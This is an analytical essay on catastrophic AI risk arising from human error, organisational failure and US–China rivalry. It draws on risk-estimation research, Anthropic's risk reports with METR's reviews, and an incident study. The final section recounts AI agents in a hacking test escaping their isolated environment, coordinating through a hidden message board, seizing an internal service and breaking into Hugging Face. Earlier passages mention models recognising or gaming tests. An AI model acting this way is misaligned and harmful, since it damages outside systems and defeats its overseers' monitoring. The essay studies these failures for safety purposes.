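# Human error and interstate rivalry as sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI

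## How human error and state rivalry can lead to an AI catastrophe

Human error and rivalry between states are two of the ways advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe, even if no one wants one. Engineers may misjudge a system they have built, and their company may have no procedure for catching the mistake. A government that fears falling behind a rival may press for speed, or may misread what the rival is doing. Much of the debate about AI risk concerns whether systems far more intelligent than people would pursue goals that people do not share. Researchers who study error and rivalry start with the people who build, test and deploy AI systems, and with the governments that press them to move faster.

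### Basic terms

Advanced AI means systems at least as capable as today's best, including any that would exceed human ability across most tasks. Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an earlier stage, artificial general intelligence, at which AI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They think superintelligence could follow soon afterwards, because AI that is good at AI research could help build its successors.

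A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death, major war or lasting loss of human control. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets a rough threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It could come suddenly, if a single system rapidly became superintelligent, or gradually, as many systems took over human work and society lost the ability to manage without them. Even gradual loss of control can end abruptly. Chin compares it to the "flash crash" of May 2010, which came after markets had spent years handing their trading over to algorithms. The algorithms reacted to one very large sell order and to each other, and US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value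 before rebounding, all within half an hour.

### Three levels, and the kinds of error

Things can go wrong in a person's judgement, in an organisation's procedures, or in relations between states. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recounts an episode of the Cuban missile crisis that involved all three. In October 1962, US warships enforcing the blockade of Cuba dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The crew were out of radio contact and did not know whether a world war had begun. A broken ventilator had let the temperature in parts of the boat rise to 140°F (60°C). The captain could launch the submarine's nuclear torpedo only with the political officer's consent, and both men were willing. Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain into waiting for orders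 from Moscow. Rivalry between the two states had put the ships there, and avoiding a launch came to depend on Arkhipov's judgement because a rule of two consents gives little protection when both men are in the same heat and lack the same information.

With AI, the person might be an engineer who misreads a test result or an officer who believes a false alarm. The organisation is usually a developer, meaning a company or public body that trains the most capable models. Its managers decide how long testing lasts and who may stop a release. Governments decide how urgent the work is and how to interpret what other governments do. These levels affect one another. For example, one government's fear of another can lead to a deadline that puts the engineer under time pressure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, includes time pressure and workload among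 the conditions that make human failure more likely.

Accident specialists classify human failures by what the person meant to do. In "The Nature and Varieties of Human Error," a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) distinguishes slips, lapses and mistakes, using examples from hospitals. A slip is an action that does not go as planned, such as a physician writing 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a nurse forgets to give a dose on time. A mistake is an action that goes as planned but follows a wrong plan, as when a junior doctor does not know that patients with kidney disease need an adjusted dose. HSE adds violations, which are knowing breaches of a rule. These are rarely malicious, and people usually commit them to get the job done. At an AI developer, a slip might be releasing the wrong version of a model. A mistake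 might be concluding that a model is safe because it passed tests of something else, and a violation might be skipping a required test to meet a launch date.

Slips, breaches and mistakes need different remedies. Training does little to prevent slips, which occur in routine work that people know well, so HSE recommends designing tasks and equipment to tolerate them. Preventing breaches requires finding out why people break the rule, which may be unworkable. The main remedy for mistakes is training based on good procedures, which is the hardest of the three for developers of advanced AI to apply. Reason considers errors certain when people meet a novel situation and are unsure what they are doing. A new generation of models often puts developers in that position, with no settled procedure to teach.

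A small error can contribute to a large disaster. At Chernobyl in 1986, an operator mishandled a control, an error Reason classes as a slip. The slip was necessary but not sufficient for the explosion.

A technical fault is often among the contributing causes. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which rewards stand in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to obtain the reward. Rendall and colleagues point to recent cases in which models broke rules meant to constrain them, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such a fault explains what a model did, but people, procedures and politics explain why its developer built it in haste, why the tests missed the fault and why nobody stopped the system in time.

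Deliberate misuse is a different problem because the harm is intended. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help such groups do far more harm. Chin lists customer checks and stronger security as measures against misuse, and better accountability and analysis of failures as measures against accidents. The distinction is not always clear. A research team that publishes a model with biological skills to speed up medicine means well, but may still help a terrorist make a weapon. A state that retaliates for an attack that never took place intends the damage it does, but acts on a false belief.

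### A hypothetical chain

Suppose state A's intelligence service reports that a developer in state B is about to overtake A's leading developer. Officials in A urge their developer to hurry, and it cuts testing of a new cyber-defence system from twelve weeks to four. In the third week, an evaluator reports that the system sometimes follows an intruder's trail out of the network it guards and into other organisations' networks. Her manager has seen several such reports come to nothing, so he leaves this one to be fixed after launch. The developer deploys the system on schedule. Some months later, during a naval stand-off, the system traces an intrusion to a server in B and disables the server, which also carries traffic for B's military command. B's officers see their communications fail during a crisis, have perhaps an hour to decide what this means, and conclude that A has begun an attack.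 They strike a naval base. A's leaders know they ordered no attack, so they see the strike as an unprovoked act of war.

An engineer could probably have fixed the technical fault in this story in a few days, but the other causes were human and political. Relations between the states created the haste, and the organisation was responsible for the four-week test. The manager made an error of judgement, or knowingly broke the company's rules if they required him to delay the launch. B's officers reasoned fairly well from the information they had. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make the position of such officers worse, because more automated warfare leaves less time for decisions in a crisis.

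Any one of several changes would have prevented the war: eight more weeks of testing, a manager without the power to dismiss the warning, or a direct line on which A's government could have explained itself within the hour. But the failures were connected, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. The mutual fear that shortened the testing also made B's officers more likely to believe they were under attack.

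### Two ways of classifying the risks

In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed four sources of catastrophic risk from AI, each with its own type of cause. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race is environmental or structural, because competition pushes companies and governments to deploy unsafe systems although this is in no one's interest. Organisational risks are accidental, like the disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. "Rogue AIs", systems that escape human control because of the goals they pursue, are an internal cause. This classification treats races and badly run organisations as seriously as terrorists and rogue AIs, but a disaster with several causes falls into several categories. The chain above involves a race, an organisational failure and a misbehaving system, and the classification alone does not show how one leads to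 the next.

Chin describes a sequence from hazard to event to consequence. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is an occurrence or change of circumstances, and a consequence is the event's outcome. For biological weapons, the hazard might be a model with dangerous biological skills, the event the release of a pathogen, and the consequence mass injury and death. Separating the three helps people decide where to place safeguards, which are technical, organisational or political measures that prevent an error or limit its harm. Restrictions on what the model can do act before the pathogen is released, while pandemic preparation acts afterwards.

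Chin treats geopolitical risk as a second-order effect, in which the harm comes from the instability that a race creates and only indirectly from anything an AI system does. The hazard is a destabilised world, the event can be almost any incident, and the consequence is war. The risk is also unintentional and non-linear, so a small trigger may have very large results. Chin therefore concludes that the remedies depend less on how companies develop AI than on how governments manage their relations. This seems too strong, because in the hypothetical chain an AI system supplied the trigger, and longer testing by its developer would have removed it. Chin acknowledges that real risks overlap, and does not try to estimate the probability of any of the pathways.

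### The security dilemma

The classic explanation for why states that want only to be safe would enter a race is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to be safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) connects the dilemma with the absence of any authority that could make and enforce law between states. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own before the First World War, Britain believed the fleet was meant to be used against it. Jervis thinks the British were half right, so the dilemma does not require both sides to be innocent. Some states really are aggressive, and a rival that arms against them is not making a mistake.

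Jervis begins from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt, in which every hunter would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit, and each may still run after a rabbit because he doubts the others. Translated to AI, two states might both like best that both test their systems thoroughly. Second best is to rush while the other tests, third is that both rush, and worst is to test while the other rushes. Give these outcomes the illustrative values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let p be the probability, in one state's estimate, that its rival will hold back. Testing is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Rushing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Testing is the better choice whenever p is above one half. Now suppose that falling behind would be ruinous, and lower its value from 1 to −5. Testing is worth 9p − 5, and the state will hold back only if it is more than 87.5 per cent sure of its rival. Neither side has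 become any greedier. (If a state would rather win alone than see both hold back, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, the starting point of many formal models of races.)

Jervis argues that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see before reacting to an ambiguous sign of a threat. American officials argued over the hydrogen bomb in these terms. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States could tolerate a Soviet lead, while its advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

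AI probably makes the dilemma severe. A model that finds weaknesses in software can be used for defence or attack, and AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so states cannot easily tell what AI their rivals have or what it is for. The belief that the first superintelligence would bring world dominance also makes coming second look fatal, though whether it would be is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. If he is right, the country in second place could still defend itself and has less reason to rush. But even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

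### Who leads in December 2026

The dilemma mainly concerns the United States and China. American companies have the strongest models, and most estimates put the best Chinese ones seven to nine months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to fourteen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in the spring. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible upper end at nine months.

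The gap has looked smaller at times. In *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Axios wrote in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had "all but erased" the American lead. It had beaten leading American models in tests of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI then tested its hacking skills, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Each result covers only one kind of skill, so neither is strong evidence about the overall gap.

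The American lead in AI matters for safety because it gives developers time they could spend on testing without being overtaken. The size of the current lead may be a poor guide to how much time they have, as tilmanr and Schaeffer argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026). Part of China's capability comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might therefore slow down too.

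The size of China's lag is clearer than how hard it is trying to win. The Associated Press, in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026), describes both countries as racing while voicing concern about the risks. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They warn that China may feel compelled to start if belief in a race takes hold.

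## Estimating a danger that has no precedent

How much of a lead should go to testing depends on how dangerous the untested systems are. Insurers can estimate the risk of warehouse fires from past fires, but advanced AI has never escaped human control and killed millions of people, so decision-makers have to rely on an argument instead. The argument combines assumptions about what a system can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards would hold, to reach a conclusion such as "the risk is low". Judging the risk therefore includes judging the argument, which people do badly in several well-studied ways, although psychologists have mostly studied these errors using questions with known answers.

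### How estimates go wrong

Overconfidence is the best documented of these failings. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked business students for ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained quantities such as American egg production. About 43 per cent of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of the expected 2 per cent. Training roughly halved the error rate. Experts can be overconfident in their own field too. For *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (1976), Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way, and to give a range that each thought had an even chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. One embankment is a small test, but Philip Tetlock found the same tendency in thousands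 of political forecasts by 284 experts (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time.

Motivated reasoning shifts people's estimates towards what suits them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and offered a bonus for predicting the judge's award. Students who knew they would play the injured rider predicted about $18,500 more than those who would play the driver. When students learned their role only after reading the file, the gap was about $7,000. The bias seems to enter while people read the evidence. This matters for AI developers because their staff read test results knowing what a release is worth to their employer.

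The physicist Richard Feynman found a much larger gap when he investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman thought the managers might have wanted to reassure the government that paid for the programme, or might have believed their figure and not talked to the engineers.

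Groups can make matters worse. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that close-knit groups suppress doubts to preserve agreement. His main case was the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, which several of President Kennedy's advisers doubted without pressing the point. The military's written assessment gave the plan a "fair chance", by which the officer responsible later said he had meant about 30 per cent. Janis chose his cases knowing how they ended, so they cannot show that close-knit groups fail more often than quarrelsome ones. Laboratory tests of his theory have also had mixed results. The evidence for simple conformity is better. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judging the length of lines went along with a unanimous wrong majority in about a third of trials. When one other person answered correctly, those errors fell to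 about a quarter of that level.

People also tend to treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 safe returns. If the risk per flight is p, the chance of 24 safe flights is (1 − p)^24. That is 79 per cent for the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and almost 100 per cent for the managers' estimate, so the safe flights gave little reason to prefer one estimate to the other. Even with a risk of 12 per cent per flight, 24 flights in a row would be safe about one time in twenty. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

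AI's safety record is even weaker evidence than the shuttle's. The shuttles were similar from flight to flight, whereas each new generation of models can do things that the last could not. And any record that people are alive to read will show no human extinction, however likely extinction was.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should conclude from an expert argument that some catastrophe is extremely unlikely. One of their examples was the assurance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

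P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is usually the only number experts report. P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed. In that case, readers are back to whatever they would have believed without the argument, and the flaw alone doesn't make the catastrophe likely.

Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a million but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 10 per cent. The chance that the analysis is right contributes 0.000001 × 0.999, or almost exactly one in a million, to the total risk. The chance that it is wrong contributes 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the analysts refined their estimate to one in a billion, the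 total would fall by only about 1 per cent, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total.

A second argument for the same conclusion can help a great deal if it would not fail for the same reasons as the first. Two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, for unrelated reasons, will both be flawed one time in a million. If both depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being false, the total risk stays above 1 in 20,000 no matter how many more arguments rest on that assumption.

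The method's weak point is that the other two numbers are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues suggest the rate at which journals retract papers as one rough guide to P(not A), but an argument about a new kind of AI has no comparable record. P(X|not A) is even harder to estimate. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists gave a median probability of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, gave 0.38 per cent, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Replacing the example's 10 per cent with 3 per cent gives a total of about 1 in 32,000, and using 0.38 per cent gives about 1 in 210,000. The formula can't show which group is right, though on either estimate one in a million is too low. It can also make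 any fear look serious if someone picks a large enough P(X|not A), so that number needs its own justification.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to release about 5 megatons, but it released 15.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6, which produces tritium when struck by a neutron. The tritium then fuses and releases energy. They treated lithium-7, more than half of the lithium, as nearly inert because they expected it to absorb a neutron and then decay too slowly to affect the explosion. But a fast neutron can also break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium fed the fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands,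 which the Americans did not evacuate until days later, and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. One of the boat's crew died that September.

Checking the arithmetic or adding a margin of uncertainty to each quantity would not have exposed the error, because the calculation left out the lithium-7 reaction that mattered. The success of the first large American hydrogen device, in 1952, gave no information about lithium-7 either, because that device used liquid deuterium. Los Alamos physicists had also calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion could not set the atmosphere alight. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) compares the two calculations and concludes that one success in two is not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

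### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

AI developers now make arguments of this kind about their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models, meaning actions that pursue aims the developer did not intend, to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers models up to 15 July, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that this is up from "very low" in the previous report. Anthropic also revised a rating for chemical and biological weapons because it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters meant to catch dangerous uses.

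Anthropic's case on misalignment consists of eight claims and relies heavily on the first, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs Anthropic would notice. Anthropic had found no severe hidden misalignment in its models, but that is reassuring only to the extent that it would have found any that existed. Suppose the chance of such misalignment is 10 per cent before testing, and the tests never raise false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent if the tests would catch nine cases in ten, but only to about 7 per cent if they would catch three in ten. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty, listing among its report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

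METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less trust in the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

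One can accept the conclusion and still reject much of the case for it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, the combined chance is 1 in 5,000. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned but the chance that it could cause a catastrophe is 1 in 10, the combined chance rises to 1 in 50. A judgement that rests on limited capability therefore has to be made again for every model, and capability is becoming hard to measure. In June METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5, one of the models the risk report covers, and could not establish an upper bound on what it could do. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and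 getting harder to measure.

The reviewers called their October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before the company agreed to give METR wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR (2026) had raised the same doubt about detection in March, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were.

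An episode from the summer lends the doubt some support. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, which staff discovered in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The second result is much stronger evidence than the first, but someone who read in July that the company had searched its records and found three cases could not have known how limited that search was.

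Better reviewing may not be enough. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that outsiders cannot yet strictly verify such reports, because companies don't make standardised claims that evidence could clearly refute. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests.

### Experts who changed their minds

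Estimates of when a danger will arrive are no steadier than estimates of its size. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes its probabilities and revises them in public. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a leading company would keep even if doing so meant laying off all its human software engineers, was late 2029. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved it to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident".

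Less than three months later they sharply shortened their timelines. The new forecast concerns a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

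METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI. This was the largest single piece of evidence for Lifland and colleagues, who calculated from it that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a figure that high by November.

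A surprise of that size should lower a forecaster's trust in the model as well as change the predicted date. Suppose a forecaster was 80 per cent confident in a model that gave the result a 4 per cent chance, while the alternatives gave it 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, their confidence in the model should fall to 29 per cent. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusions.

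The new forecast is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. The forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, but several of them use the same METR estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A sensible safeguard plan would prepare for the early dates without assuming they are right.

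### A procedure

A group can start by having each member write down a probability, a date and a definition of the event before hearing anyone else's view. The Bay of Pigs planners might have hesitated if they had read that the chance of success was "30 per cent" rather than "fair". Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that a short course in probability made volunteers' forecasts roughly a tenth more accurate. However, most of their questions had answers within a year, and nobody can score forecasts of events expected once in ten thousand years.

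The next step is to list the assumptions that would change the conclusion if they were false, and to estimate how likely each is to hold. Five independent assumptions that are each 95 per cent likely to hold leave a 23 per cent chance that at least one fails. This step has the least support, because it rests mainly on cases such as Castle Bravo, seen in hindsight. People can also list only the assumptions they know they are making, so Castle Bravo's designers might well have left out the one about lithium-7.

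Looking for ways a plan could fail is a partial remedy for overconfidence. In a "premortem", a method developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, the team imagines that the plan has already failed and explains why. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that people judged more accurately how likely their answer was to be right after writing down a reason against it, but not after writing down a reason for it. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students assess a plan for a flu epidemic and found that premortems lowered their confidence in it more than ordinary criticism did, but the study did not test whether premortems improve plans.

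The lawsuit experiment suggests that independent reviewers should see the evidence before they have a stake in the answer. Review has changed what developers publish. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic prepared changes. But no one has compared reviewed and unreviewed risk reports with what later happened. A reviewer who works from the company's data may also repeat the company's mistakes.

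Finally, deciding in advance what result would change a decision can help people abandon a failing choice. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students who had chosen a failing investment themselves put about another $13 million into it, while students who had inherited the choice put in about $9 million. Medicine offers evidence for the remedy. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found that 17 of 30 large heart-disease trials published before 2000 showed a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

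In the hypothetical chain, the rule for the cyber-defence system might have been to postpone the launch after one confirmed entry into an outside network. The evaluator's report in the third week would then have postponed the launch, whatever her manager thought of earlier warnings.

Real thresholds are often less clear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. There can be good reasons to revise an ambiguous threshold, but if the developer can revise it alone after seeing the results, the threshold no longer constrains the developer.

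## Tracing an AI incident to its organisational causes

An incident that does limited harm can reveal how a developer's safeguards would fail in a worse one. Investigators can study the logs and alerts and interview the people who had to decide how to respond. They often find the technical fault early, but to find the organisational causes they have to ask who knew about the danger and when, who could have stopped the work, and why those people let it continue. The only people who knew of a warning may have had no authority to stop the work.

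A good first step is to write a timeline of what people knew, separate from the timeline of what the system did. For each date, investigators record what evidence a person had, what they had the power to do, and what they did. Messages and logs from the time are better evidence than interviews, because people remember their doubts differently once they know the outcome.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

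In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. They got past its restrictions and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

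OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working alone left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced an alert from a security tool to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

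The agents' activity then overloaded an internal service, which failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found signs that the agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders opened a security incident, took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected its data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they connected the break-in to their own models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week.

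It is fairly clear who knew about the message board and when. A team knew in May and responders knew in June, but according to OpenAI the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that it existed or what it meant. The people who could have stopped the work included whoever received the on-call advice and whoever approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI has given little explanation of why they let it continue. It describes its report as technical and says it is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs.

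Even the company's judgement of those signs varies. The technical report says that some of them "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on the same day, says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting a failure.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a pessimistic account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sometimes combine into a disaster however careful the staff are. A complex system has parts that interact in ways its operators do not expect and cannot immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in. Perrow called such disasters "normal accidents" because they result from the structure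 of the system, although they may be rare.

His leading example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Extra safety equipment can make such a system worse by adding parts that interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate the designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

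The OpenAI incident fits the first half of the theory well. Tests that staff had set up as separate turned out to be connected, and the agents combined weaknesses that might each have looked minor. The second half fits only the last few days. Agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, which left little time to intervene for anyone who did not already know what to look for. But in the six weeks before that, which included a halt in testing, people could have intervened without time pressure. Perrow classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, meaning that they usually have time to recover from a mistake.

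Calling the break-in a normal accident would therefore excuse decisions that people had time to make differently. In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001), Andrew Hopkins made a similar objection about Perrow's own example. The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, where operators also misread the water level at first. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident. The theory may fit AI developers better in future, since faster and more capable agents leave people less time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

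### Safeguards with holes

James Reason devised the best-known model of how accidents get past several safeguards. His *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000) compares each safeguard to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from active failures, such as an operator's slip. Others come from latent conditions, which designers and managers create and which may do no harm for years.

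An investigator using this model lists the safeguards that should have stopped the harm and asks what was wrong with each. OpenAI had isolated the test environment, but imperfectly. It had left out the filters and instructions that restrain its AI models when customers use them, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. A third safeguard, automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning, covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Security alerts worked on 27 June and 5 July, and the remaining safeguard was the judgement of the staff who received them.

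OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates what monitoring would have achieved in July, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Staff would also have had to act on the alert. If the monitor had a 90 per cent chance of raising the alarm, and staff had a one in three chance of stopping the test when it did, the chance of preventing the break-in would have been 30 per cent.

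The model can also make a row of safeguards look stronger than it is, because a single cause can disable several of them at once, which engineers call a common cause failure. Four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in 10,000. If a single cause also disables all four one time in 100, total failure becomes about a hundred times as likely. At OpenAI, the common cause may have been confidence in the isolated environment. Staff who believe that nothing can get out have less reason to monitor what happens inside, or to stop a test when it triggers an alert.

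In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same problem for methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. Each method may well fail under some conditions, so combining several gives much more protection only if they fail under different conditions.

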